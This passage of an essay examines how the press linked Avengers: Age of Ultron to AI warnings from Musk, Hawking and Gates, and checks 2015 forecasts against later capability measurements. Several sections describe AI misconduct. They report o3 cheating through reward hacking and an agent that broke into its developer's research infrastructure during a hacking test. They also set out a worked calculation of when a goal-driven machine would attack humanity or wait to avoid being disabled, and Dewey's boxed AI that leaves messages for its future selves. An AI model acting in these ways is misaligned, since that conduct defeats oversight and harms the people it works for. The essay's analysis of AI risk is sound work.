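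Van Winkle quoted Musk's demon comparison at length and went no further, which was fair enough for a short comic post. Within about two weeks, Musk had given the press both a spam filter that kills people because of its instructions and a demon that presumably wants to hurt them. The demon was much easier to put beside a trailer in which Ultron looks forward to hearing people scream, and Musk is to blame for some of the evil-robot coverage that followed.

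### The week of the American release

On 1 May the neuroscientist E. Paul Zehr took a more serious approach in Discover's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), using the film to introduce recent research and the warnings from Musk, Gates and Hawking. The Ultron he describes, drawn largely from the comics, wants to survive and to bring peace and order to the universe by eliminating all other intelligent life.

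Zehr could have used that sentence to explain misspecified goals well, since it combines a widely shared aim with a method nobody would accept, but he wrote about AI's independence instead. He described a Google DeepMind program that had learned to play video games and outperformed humans in more than half of those the researchers tried. Zehr thought it was "basically thinking on its own" and considered this relevant to the chance of an AI going rogue.

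His remedy was the computer scientist Susan Epstein's suggestion to build less capable machines that leave jobs such as pattern recognition to people. That would limit the damage, as keeping Ultron off the internet would, but it wouldn't correct a bad objective.

Zehr also reported that Hawking had written in his 2014 article that AI could be the "worst mistake in history". In the article, the mistake is dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Hawking and his co-authors thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and they wanted people to prepare for it, but a reader of Discover would have thought they were against AI altogether.

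ScienceAlert used the film to introduce an online video by the science presenter Joe Hanson, who calls Ultron "artificial intelligence gone pure evil". The post concedes that it's just a movie, but gives Hawking and Musk as the reason to think seriously about it anyway. It then reassures readers that current AI can only perform, or fail at, the single task it was designed for. Its only explanation for why a machine would turn on people is the word "evil". The video series Because Science also cited the two men's warnings on 30 April, in Nerdist's *How Soon Will We Reach ULTRON-level AI?* (2015), and asked when "sentient, Ultron-level AI" would arrive.

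In *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* (2015), published by Hollywood's trade association, the Motion Picture Association, the writer James Barrat cited Hawking, Gates and Musk as people who shared his fears. He expected a superintelligence to be very powerful in pursuing its goals and unwilling to let anyone unplug it, which is different from the evil in the article's title.

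### "Goals aligned with ours"

Hawking's Zeitgeist talk is the clearest case of a warning about goals that the press turned into a story about a robot revolt. In *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) nicknamed the talk "A Brief History of Intelligence" because it began with the first living things. Hawking argued that an earthworm's brain is not different in kind from a computer, and that evolution implies our brains are not different in kind from an earthworm's. He concluded that computers can, in principle, match or exceed human intelligence. He added that they were doubling their speed and memory every two years, much faster than people could improve themselves.

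He concluded that computers were "likely to overtake humans in intelligence at some point in the next 100 years", and that when they did, we would need to make sure they had "goals aligned with ours". The quotations are from a transcript in *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021). Tech Monitor quoted the talk at some length, in almost the same words.

Most other outlets took their quotations from the trade site Techworld, whose report also ran as CIO's *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years* (2015). In that version, Hawking says that computers "will overtake humans with AI at some within the next 100 years". The word "point" is missing after "some", and the copying is easy to trace because the same error appears in Silicon UK, Ubergizmo, MailOnline, Business Insider and Computerworld. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified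 of artificial intelligence* (2015) restored the word. But Techworld had also changed "are likely to" to "will", and all these outlets, including Salon, repeated that change, so readers got a firmer prediction than Hawking had made.

The headlines changed Hawking's wording again. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015) was typical. MailOnline ran *Our robot overlords will take over in 100 YEARS* (2015), and Computerworld ran Gaudin's *Stephen Hawking fears robots could take over in 100 years* (2015). All three mention robots, a word that doesn't occur in the transcript. Hawking had said "overtake", which means that computers become more intelligent than we are, but the headline writers turned this into "take over", which means that they rule us. He asked for aligned goals so that computers overtaking us would not lead to their taking over.

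Silicon UK opened by suggesting that people who had seen *Age of Ultron* might "shift uncomfortably in their seats" at Hawking's warning. It said humanity had "just 100 years left before the machines take over", treating the far end of Hawking's range as a deadline. A line above the article borrowed from *2001*, a subheading read "Judgement Day", as in the second *Terminator* film, and the article ended by inviting readers to take a quiz about computers in the movies. Silicon UK included Hawking's sentence about goals a few paragraphs down but did not comment on it.

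Ubergizmo (2015), a gadget site, went furthest. It listed *2001*, *Terminator* and *Age of Ultron* as films in which an AI becomes sentient and tries to destroy the human race. It said that whether this would really happen remained to be seen, but that Hawking "has predicted that it will". As evidence it quoted the sentence in which he asks for aligned goals, and so presented his advice on avoiding a disaster as a prediction of one.

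Little of this alarm came from the film. MailOnline came up with a "robot uprising" without mentioning Ultron, and its summary of the January letter describes machines that "begin acting against their programming", which is almost the reverse of a machine that follows a bad instruction too well. Other editors stayed calm. Business Insider's May story, *In the next 100 years 'computers will overtake humans'* (2015), doesn't mention Ultron either, and the rest of its headline said that we need to be prepared. Silicon UK and Ubergizmo added the film to a story that other newsrooms had already made frightening.

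They also missed the passage in the talk that fits the film best. Hawking was discussing autonomous weapons and recalled the "flash crash" of 2010, when computerised trading sent the stock market into a sudden fall. He wondered what such a crash would look like in defence, and asked whether we should arm advanced AI systems and turn our defence over to them, given the doubts about controlling them. Stark wants to do this with the Ultron program, and a reporter looking for a connection with the film could have built an article on it. Hawking himself said that an explosive growth in machine intelligence might play out differently than in the movies.

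Hawking addressed his press coverage in October 2015, when he took questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI wrote that he always had "The Terminator Conversation" with his classes, explaining that the danger was software ruthlessly optimising a function that people had written. He added that the press often presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote in an answer collected in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He explained that somebody running a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the area without having anything against ants.

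### Six articles compared

| Article | Use of the film | Account of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, Business Insider, October 2014 | The latest film to make AI look bad | Malicious programming at first, then people as an obstacle to a robot's objective |
| Van Winkle, The Mary Sue, October 2014 | A joke about Musk | A demon nobody can control |
| Zehr, Discover, May 2015 | A way into research and the warnings | Peace by elimination, but mostly AI that acts independently |
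| ScienceAlert, 2015 | An introduction to a video | "Pure evil" |
| Silicon UK, May 2015 | An opening line | A takeover, with Hawking's remark about goals left unexplained |
| Ubergizmo, May 2015 | An example of what Hawking supposedly predicts | Sentient machines that try to destroy us |

Smith and Zehr came closest to explaining a goal problem, but neither took it from Musk or Hawking. Smith was thinking about how robots make decisions, and Zehr was describing the villain's ambitions. The two outlets that printed Hawking's words about goals didn't discuss them. "Goals aligned with ours" may sound too obvious to need explaining, since most people would assume that a machine has whatever goals its makers gave it. A reporter who didn't know that this can go wrong would not see the phrase as news.

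Writers who drew on Bostrom explained the film better. Popular Science had asked him about Ultron and brought up perverse instantiation. The blog Opus, in *Avengers: Age of Ultron and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, defended the speed of Ultron's turn to villainy with long extracts from a 2013 article by Ross Andersen, who had interviewed Bostrom and his colleague Daniel Dewey. Andersen warned that if an AI acts in the physical world, "you need to be very specific about the goals you give it." Dewey's example, an AI that tears the Earth apart to make solar panels, is much like Bostrom's machine for settling the Riemann hypothesis. The post doesn't mention Musk or Hawking. Two examples don't prove much, but they show that a better explanation was available to anyone writing about the film, with part of it online since 2013.

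### Musk as Tony Stark

Journalists already called Musk the real Tony Stark, which gave them another reason to bring him into stories about the film. TechCrunch's report of the MIT talk, reposted as *Elon Musk Compares Building Artificial Intelligence To "Summoning The Demon"* (2014), introduces him as a "Living, Breathing Tony Stark". In Van Winkle's headline, he was now "officially" Stark. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* (2014) compares his warnings about AI to Stark's warnings about high-tech weapons in the wrong hands.

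In *Age of Ultron*, however, Stark builds Ultron in secret and brushes Banner's doubts aside rather than warning anybody about AI. Of the film's characters, he comes closest to the man with the pentagram. The Christian Science Monitor avoided this mismatch with Musk by using the Stark of the earlier films, who turns against the arms trade. Smith described Stark creating Ultron and called Stark a character inspired by Musk in the same sentence, without remarking on how odd that was. Van Winkle noticed the mismatch and was relieved that "our real-world Tony Stark" was having second thoughts beforehand.

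Smith was also too definite about where the character comes from. Stark first appeared in Marvel's comics in 1963, eight years before Musk's birth. Musk's influence was on Robert Downey Jr.'s performance, and Downey described it to Fortune in Mehta's *Robert Downey* (2013). While preparing for the first *Iron Man* film, he wanted to interview Musk, who was not yet a household name, and John Underkoffler, an interface designer whose company had built a working version of the gesture-controlled screens in *Minority Report*.

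Downey took his technical ideas from Underkoffler, including how Stark would move information around with his hands, and drew on Musk for the character's spirit. He admired Musk as somebody who "literally had decided to become a rocket scientist", and connected this with Stark, who leaves something he does very well for something much riskier. But he said the similarities "kind of end" with Musk's amazing self-agency, and that the part also had a little of the aviator and film producer Howard Hughes in it. The second film strengthened the association with Musk, because its makers shot some of it at a SpaceX site and gave him a brief appearance as himself.

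Downey drew on Musk's daring when he played Tony Stark, but he did so years before the 2014 warnings about AI. Nothing suggests that Musk's opinions about AI influenced the character, let alone Stark's decision to build Ultron.

The comparison had more substance than the jokes of 2014 suggest. Musk had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, and told CNBC that he did it to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported, after asking the company, that it was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. In December 2015 Musk helped to found OpenAI, which set out to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and in 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. He thinks AI may be the greatest danger to the world and responds by helping to build it, which gives him a good deal in common with the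 Stark of *Age of Ultron*, though hardly anyone could have meant that in October 2014.

Popular Science made a similar joke, but without Stark or anyone else who had built an Ultron. Erik Sofge, who thought the warnings were overblown, cast Gates, Hawking and Musk as the heroes and called them the "nascent A.I. Avengers". He said they lacked only some muscle and any sign that superintelligence was a tangible threat.

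### Did the film and the warnings influence each other?

In the Associated Press interviews published as *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' stars discuss the positive effects, drawbacks of technology* (2015), one actor said it was "not an accident" that the movie had surfaced in the culture's "collective subconscious" while Musk and Hawking were speaking out. Another said, "If Elon Musk says it's the end of humanity, then I'm scared."

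The warnings came too late to give Whedon the idea. It is harder to rule out that a shared mood influenced both the film and the warnings, but the comics already had a murderous Ultron, so the mood isn't needed to explain the character.

Judging by what Musk, Hawking and Gates said, the film didn't prompt their warnings either. Musk was reading Bostrom, and *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* (2015) names *Superintelligence* as part of the motive for his $10 million. Scientific American thought that all three men were responding to Tegmark's initiative. That slightly overstates his role, since Gates was answering a stranger on Reddit and Hawking was talking about his speech equipment. But Tegmark did co-write the first article, and his institute drafted the letter and received Musk's money. The only film that any of the three used as a starting point in these statements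 was *Transcendence*.

The articles can't show whether the film made the public more worried; that would take surveys. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, came close to claiming that it did. ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), a notice for a debate that June, said that fears like Musk's had gripped the popular imagination "in no small part" because of popular culture. It listed *Age of Ultron* with *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys* but offered no evidence of their influence. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book already had the media "buzzing" with concern by December 2014, before the film came out.

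The articles show that editors found the pairing useful. Hawking's name made a film about a robot seem more important, and Ultron's face made a sentence about aligned goals easier to illustrate. *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*, a Manchester University web page, pairs Gates's mild Reddit answer about machines that would first do a lot of our jobs with a picture of "the bad guy Ultron".

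## What did researchers and science writers say the film got right and wrong?

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote Hawking's 2014 article, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the goals of AI since the early 2000s, were the researchers best placed to judge Ultron as an example of a wrong goal, but neither seems to have commented on the film. Russell later discussed screen AIs in a Penguin video, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Breaks Down Artificial Intelligence in Films & TV*, but its blurb, which lists examples from *Terminator 2* to *WALL-E*, doesn't mention Ultron. He came closest in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he called Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines leading armies of killer robots "just silly". The real problem, he wrote, is that AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what we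 want.

In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) found it "bizarre" that people mention science fiction whenever machine intelligence comes up. He answered Popular Science's questions about controlling AI, but it was the magazine that linked Ultron to perverse instantiation. The people who commented on the film itself were a neuroscientist, several computer scientists and a few bloggers.

### Would a clever machine reason so badly?

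In The Conversation's *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us* (2015), Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, examined Ultron's motive and opportunity. He wrote that films usually give AI one of two motives. The first is self-preservation, which drives HAL and Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, but McOwan thought we were unlikely to give our existing software any cause to feel threatened. The second is an excess of logic. Ultron believes that he can protect the Earth only by wiping out humanity, which reminded McOwan of a computer that prefers a stopped clock to one running two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is right twice a day. He called this "brittle logic combined with indifference to life" and thought it was at odds with real AI, which could already handle uncertainty mathematically and which people build to provide useful services.

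His own example counts against this, because the computer in it needed a better objective, which better logic would not have provided. Its reasoning about the clocks is correct if the aim is to show exactly the right time as often as possible, since the stopped clock is right twice a day and the slow clock never is. A computer that was unsure whether the slow clock was one, two or three seconds behind would still choose the stopped one, because the slow clock would always be wrong in all three cases. If the aim is to be as close as possible to the right time, the slow clock is far better, because it is two seconds off, while the stopped clock is off by three hours on average.

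If a machine's goal is to minimize the number of wars, its skill with uncertainty only affects when it attacks us. Suppose it isn't sure it could exterminate humanity. Policing the world gives 2 wars a year, exterminating humanity gives 0.001, and a failed attempt leaves the usual 10. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt gives an expected 10(1 − *p*) + 0.001*p* wars a year, which is less than 2 only if *p* is above about 0.8. So the machine will police us peacefully while it thinks its chance of success is below about 80%, and attack once it thinks the chance is higher.

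Uncertainty about the goal would help more than the uncertainty about facts in the systems McOwan had in mind. A machine that wasn't sure what its designer wanted would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, and Russell has argued for building AI this way. Nobody has to program indifference to life into software. An app that finds the nearest Italian restaurant is indifferent to life too, but it does no harm because it can't do much.

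Two other writers came closer to the problem of goals by faulting how Ultron interpreted his instructions. Godwin wrote that Ultron treated a directive to protect the planet as a "green light" for human extinction, but also complained about Ultron's ego. Christianity Today's reviewer traced Ultron to the "absolute worst interpretation" of Stark's wish to protect the world, but also thought Ultron was scared.

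McOwan thought the film had a stronger case on opportunity. Machines already made lending decisions, traded shares and helped to pick people for travel watch lists. Military robots could identify targets, though a person still had to approve an attack. These systems would have to work together to take over the world, and McOwan doubted they could, because programmers had written them in different languages, with different ways of storing data and incompatible rules. He thought it about as likely as an Apple computer connecting to an alien spaceship, as one does in *Independence Day*.

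The film partly avoids this objection, because Stark designed the Iron Legion to take orders from a single AI. The objection has also weakened since 2015, because today's models can read most kinds of data and write code to connect one system to another. McOwan conceded that separate systems might work together if we gave them a lot of help. People now give AI agents that help every day, because access to email and company files makes an agent more useful.

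### Would we understand its plan?

Godwin's main complaint was that Ultron is too easy to understand. He expected the actions of a real superintelligence to be opaque, perhaps "impenetrable to human logic and motivations". Ultron trades quips with Stark, gets into fights, and chooses what Godwin calls a "brute force extinction scheme", which the heroes understand and stop.

Godwin thinks a real superintelligence could make much better use of time. It might think so fast that a day would be like a human lifetime, and since it would not grow old, it could also make plans that took many lifetimes. People are good at noticing sudden changes but bad at reacting to slow threats such as global warming, so a rogue AI might do best by watching, waiting and giving "gentle nudges".

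Bostrom had made a similar point in Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* in September 2014, seven months before the film opened. He said novels and films have a "good-story bias" because they can only explore entertaining scenarios. For example, he imagined a small team with different skills who must overcome personal difficulties to defeat an apparently invincible machine. He guessed that the machine's single weakness would be "some sort of emotional hang-up". This is a fair summary of *Age of Ultron*. He thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until suddenly we were all dead. He said human writers devise film AIs' plans to satisfy an audience, while a real superintelligence's plans would very likely work.

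Godwin says the war-counting machine should wait before attacking us. The film is unrealistic on this point because an audience needs a villain it can follow. Waiting would allow more wars in the meantime, but it could still lead to fewer overall. Suppose the machine has a 90% chance of exterminating us today, and would have a 99% chance after 50 years of quiet policing. Over 1,000 years, attacking now gives an expected 1,001 wars, nearly all from the 10% chance that it fails. Waiting gives about 196, including 100 during the 50 years of policing.

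But this assumes that nobody disables it in the meantime. If people did so just before it attacked, the world would go back to 10 wars a year and the total would be 9,600. A risk of about 9% is enough to make attacking at once the better choice. Ultron has no reason to make speeches, but he is right to hurry. The Avengers hunt him from his first night and a rival AI is awake within days, so his risk is much higher than 9%.

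Godwin's objection to the banter has held up less well. He thought it was hubris to imagine that the crowning achievement of AI would be recognisably human, and gave Spader's quips as the example. Developers have since trained models on enormous amounts of human writing, and those models can trade quips at length. They also often reason in words that people can read, which is how METR could show o3 its own plan to cheat. But we can infer little about what a system will do from how human it sounds, and readable reasoning can mislead, as it did one of the monitors Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 attack. Godwin's advice not to count on transparency is still good, though he expected the opacity to be more obvious.

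### Is Ultron's turn too fast?

A reviewer on the website The Sci-Fi Christian (2015) enjoyed the film as a Frankenstein story but thought Stark and Banner decide to activate Ultron "too fast to be fully convincing". The neuroscientist Zehr gives some reason to find their haste believable. He writes that scientists often push ahead because they can, without fully considering whether they should, and that we tend not to recognise a dangerous boundary until we have crossed it.

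More critics complained about Ultron himself. Alex Abad-Santos thought Ultron went too quickly from his birth to his dream of wiping out the world. Christopher Orr joked that Ultron had hardly woken up before he broke up "a perfectly good house party" and announced that he would eradicate humanity. Jason Morehead of the blog Opus quoted both critics and admitted that the turn feels rushed, but defended it using Andersen's 2013 essay on Bostrom and Dewey.

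Andersen argues that we can't predict what an AI will do by imagining a smarter version of ourselves. Empathy and our other impulses come from evolution and culture, and a machine may not have them. Bostrom told him to think of an AI as a force of nature, like a hurricane, "something strong, but indifferent".

Dewey's second point concerns an AI that people use only to answer questions. An extract in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, describes it as a computer cluster that could act on the world only through a small speaker or a text channel. Its keepers might reset it after each question so that it could not learn too much, but they would still have to tell it something about the world. It might notice that humans were using technology they could not have invented alone, or wonder why they had waited so long to switch it on.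 It might then guess that it had been reset many times, Dewey said, and start leaving messages for its future selves.

Morehead writes that this is "precisely what happens" in the film, which overstates the similarity. Dewey's machine works from scraps of information, hides what it knows and may need many attempts, whereas Ultron gets access to the whole internet at once and attacks within minutes. Dewey's example is a good argument that a clever machine would be hard to contain, but it fits Godwin's patient, secretive AI better than Ultron.

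A stronger defence of how quickly Ultron becomes a villain is that a machine with a misspecified goal doesn't have to change first. A person usually has to change a good deal before becoming a mass murderer, but the machine has had the wrong goal since someone switched it on. It only needs to learn where it is and what stands in its way, which might take a few seconds if it reads quickly. Unfortunately, this defence doesn't fit the film, which shows Ultron confused about his mission and then horrified by human violence. He does seem to change his mind, so the critics were entitled to ask why it takes him so little time.

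Some science writers thought how fast Ultron learns was the realistic part. Michael Dhar, in Live Science's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Ultron'*, wrote that Ultron masters 3,000 years of history almost instantly without the maturity to handle it, and linked this to engineers' ambition to build machines that learn. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told him that in reinforcement learning, the learner tries different actions, is rewarded for some, and gives those more weight in future.

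Dhar blamed Ultron's behaviour on immaturity, but Eliasmith's explanation points to a different cause. A system that learns from rewards learns to do whatever earns them, and if the rewards are slightly wrong, faster learning only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. This is probably how o3 picked up its habit of cheating. The 2015 Live Science article described learning from rewards but did not suggest that the rewards might be at fault.

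In the film, Ultron becomes dangerous during a single party, whereas real AI has begun to speed up its own development over months. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and thinks AI that improves itself without people may be less than a year away. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. Either way, the company's many engineers were measuring the change as it happened.

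### The forecasts of 2015

In April 2015 the Motion Picture Association's magazine asked three people how scared we should be of a real Ultron. James Barrat, who had written a book arguing that AI could end the human era, thought we should be very scared. He pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose algorithms made a $460 million error in 2012, and said that such errors "won't be okay" once algorithms control missile defence and water systems. Because he thought stopping AI was impossible, he instead favoured a proposal by the scientist Steve Omohundro to start with a simple AI whose behaviour we can prove is predictable, use it to build the next one, and continue in small steps.

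The other two worked on AI at the University of Washington. Daniel Weld called it "pretty far fetched" that an AI would develop free will and motivation and try to hurt us. He was more worried about biotechnology or an asteroid, and considered cybercrime and privacy more immediate concerns. He said computers were like "idiot savants", brilliant at arithmetic and indexing but lacking the subtle judgement required for 99.9% of what people can do. Hannaneh Hajishirzi didn't think AI would turn evil. She said AI capable of acting against its designers was at least 25 years away, so 2040 at the earliest.

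That date was not unusual. Bostrom said in the Oxford University Press interview that the typical AI expert in his survey gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Another University of Washington professor, Carlos Guestrin, was just as relaxed in TheWrap's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron,' 'Ex Machina' Reflect Hollywood's Growing Obsession With Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He said that people who were wary of the internet still shopped on Amazon because privacy policies protected them, and that the same would happen with AI.

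Hajishirzi's forecast failed after 11 years. On 19 July 2026, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, an AI agent went beyond its task and used its peers' work to gain unauthorised access to the research infrastructure of OpenAI, its maker, according to an OpenAI report that dprkay links to. If "acting against its designers" requires ill will, the case doesn't count, and Anthropic found no malice in the Claude models that attacked outside companies during its tests. Hajishirzi may still be right that AI won't turn evil. But she was talking about what AI would be capable of, and an AI can now get past controls that its designers intended to be effective.

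Weld's forecast is harder to judge because it combines a claim about motives with one about ability. The claim about motives doesn't address misspecified goals, since an AI can do harm without free will while pursuing an objective someone gave it. Weld was answering a question about Ultron, who seems to have free will. Weld's claim about ability can be compared with a standard measure, a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

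In August 2025 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March 2026, though the tests contain so few long tasks that the uncertainty range was about 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of the tasks involve software, and the humans in the comparison are skilled but new to the project, but a software job that takes an expert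 12 hours is still far beyond arithmetic and indexing.

Weld's view of judgement has more support. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it is hard to check whether a research idea is good. But the gap is closing here too. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

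The "idiot savant" description is also still partly accurate. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who can do one two-hour programming job can usually do most others. Weld used this kind of unevenness to argue that people who feared AI were wrongly imagining a single, brain-like ability. But an uneven system can be dangerous if it is good at harmful tasks. AI turned out to be good at hacking, so the supposedly far-fetched threat arrived as a version of the cybercrime that Weld had considered more urgent.

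In The Mary Sue's *Sci-Fi Science* (2015), science communicator Nina Nesseth explained that machines had been learning for decades, starting with Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved by playing thousands of games against itself. But she wrote that a real Ultron was not coming soon, because it would also need huge advances in grip, vision, weaponry and tough hardware. She was right about the robot, but Bostrom had already argued that the danger comes from the intelligence itself. A superintelligence without a body could manipulate people into doing things for it, and none of the 2026 break-ins needed a robot.

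In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her guess was much too conservative. If a specialist can lose confidence in a one-year forecast within two months, a forecast of at least 25 years never deserved much confidence.

Barrat's view holds up best in the comparison. He wanted developers to build in more safeguards before superintelligence, and the break-ins of 2026 showed how much of that work was left. He was less careful about films. He told the magazine that the many stories of AI gone wrong might have made viewers less sensitive to the real danger, partly because "in Hollywood movies you can bet that humans always win", but he offered no evidence about viewers and hadn't yet seen *Age of Ultron*.

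## What did audiences take from the film about AI?

James Barrat worried that Hollywood's happy endings had made people less sensitive to the danger of AI, but this was a guess about audiences, and there is little evidence to test it. We know roughly how many people saw *Age of Ultron* and that most of them enjoyed it, but nobody seems to have asked them why they thought Ultron wanted to kill everyone.

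### How many people saw it?

The first trailer drew 34.3 million views in 24 hours in October 2014. It used a song from *Pinocchio*, so many people first saw Ultron as a puppet freed from its strings, six months before they could hear him talk about evolution or Noah in the film.

The film earned about $1.4 billion worldwide. The Numbers, a box-office database, lists $459,005,868 of that from the United States and Canada. Dividing this by the average 2015 ticket price of $8.43, reported in CBS News' *Movie ticket prices in U.S. hit all-time high* (2016), gives roughly 54.4 million tickets. Smokefree Media, a University of California site that records smoking in films, lists 54,449,094 tickets sold, which is the unrounded result of the same division rather than a count.

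The real number was probably lower. The film opened on 1 May, and Digital Trends' *The average movie ticket price reached an all time high last quarter* (2015) gives an average of $8.61 for April to June, which lowers the estimate to 53.3 million. Some people also paid extra to see the film in IMAX, which brought in 9.6% of the opening weekend's takings, according to Boxoffice Pro. Rotten Tomatoes' *Weekend Box Office* mentions a New York cinema that charged $22 for IMAX 3D and still sold out some shows. Dividing by $8.61 counts each person who paid $22 as more than two and a half people.

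The average ticket price already partly reflects the higher price of 3D tickets, which made up 15% of the year's sales. But *Age of Ultron* was showing in 3D at 2,761 of its 4,276 American cinemas, so it probably sold more than its share of expensive tickets. If its average ticket cost a dollar more than the quarter's average, it sold 47.8 million tickets. Cheaper children's tickets would raise that figure slightly. The data support only a rough estimate of 50 million, or about one ticket for every seven people in the United States and Canada. Some people went twice, and many others waited to see it on disc or television.

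The opening weekend's audience was 59% male and 59% over 25, and Boxoffice Pro reported that families made up 22% of it. That weekend brought in only about two-fifths of the film's American box office total, and the keenest fans tend to go first, so later audiences may have looked different. People polled at cinemas by CinemaScore gave the film an average grade of A.

Two-thirds of the film's box office revenue came from foreign markets, the largest of which was China, at $240 million. Reviews there were mixed, partly because the translation was so literal that people suspected it came from Google Translate. Ultron's reasoning is hard to follow even in English, where whether he expects anyone to survive depends on the tense of one verb.

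### Who did viewers think was in charge?

The best glimpse of how viewers understood Ultron comes from test screenings before the release. Marvel had shot a nightmare that Wanda gives Thor, in which Tom Hiddleston appeared as Loki, who led the alien invasion and carried the scepter in the first *Avengers* film. In ET Online's *Tom Hiddleston Reveals the Real Reason Loki Wasn't in 'Avengers'*, Hiddleston says test audiences thought that "because I was in it, I was controlling Ultron". He told Variety much the same in an interview quoted by The Independent, and said that Marvel, which cut the scene, had found it confusing.

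Some viewers looked for a villain, such as Loki, behind Ultron, even though the machine had plans of its own. Viewers who understood that a peacekeeper might see people as the problem would not have needed a hidden villain to explain what Ultron does.

It was a sensible guess, though. Loki uses the scepter to take over people's minds in the first film, and Ultron comes out of the scepter's gem. Audiences also know that a studio doesn't usually bring back a popular villain for a single dream scene. The evidence is second-hand, because Hiddleston was repeating what Marvel had told him, and he gave no numbers. Whedon gave a different reason for cutting Loki, and the two may both be true. Uproxx's *Tom Hiddleston Knows Exactly Why Loki Was Cut From 'Avengers'* quotes him as saying that the film was already so full that Loki made "too many voices in the chorus".

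Removing Loki left Ultron as the only suspect but didn't explain why he wanted anybody dead. The Disney+ blurb later came closer to an explanation, saying he sought "world peace" through mass extinction. Anyone who remembers the film that way remembers its central paradox, but perhaps not the reason for it, since a liar could also promise peace while planning extinction. The blurb's quotation marks around "world peace" even suggest that Ultron doesn't mean it.

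### What did pollsters ask?

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before they saw the film. Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, a month before the American release. Asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", 16% said very worried and 28% somewhat worried. Men, who made up most of the film's opening audience, were about as worried as women. The pollsters also repeated a question from 1987. Since then, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good had risen only from 39% to 42%, but the share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20% to 11%.

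Asking the same people again that summer would have shown whether they had become more worried, although Hawking's speech in May would have made it hard to tell whether the film was the cause. It still would not have shown what they had understood from the film, because a person who expects robots to hate us and a person who expects them to follow a bad instruction would both say "very worried".

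CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) is the closest thing to a poll about AI films from the period. Interviewers telephoned 1,021 American adults between 5 and 9 February and asked them to choose the best film about AI. *I, Robot* came first with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18%, and one in five had seen none of the films offered. *Age of Ultron* isn't among the films named in the results, though it had come out nine months earlier.

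Ultron's influence on audiences is harder to judge because *I, Robot* (2004) had made the same point more plainly eleven years earlier. In that film, a computer that is supposed to protect people decides that it must take away their freedom to do so. Viewers who saw Ultron as a guardian with a badly chosen goal could have learned the idea there.

When CBS News also asked whether devices with AI should have an off button, 68% said it was a good idea, while 15% chose the answer that it was pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. The poll was partly a joke (another question was about where to hide from a robot army), but that answer fits Ultron, who resists when J.A.R.V.I.S. suggests that he shut down. It would also fit the machine that counts wars. Nobody asked the 15% why they expected this.

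Pollsters seem to think of *Age of Ultron* as a superhero film rather than an AI film, and some viewers may do the same. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023), 2,201 American adults gave their opinions of 25 "films about AI" and said how realistic the AI in each one was. The list included *Tomorrowland* and the *Resident Evil* series but not *Age of Ultron*.

### How much do people learn about AI from films?

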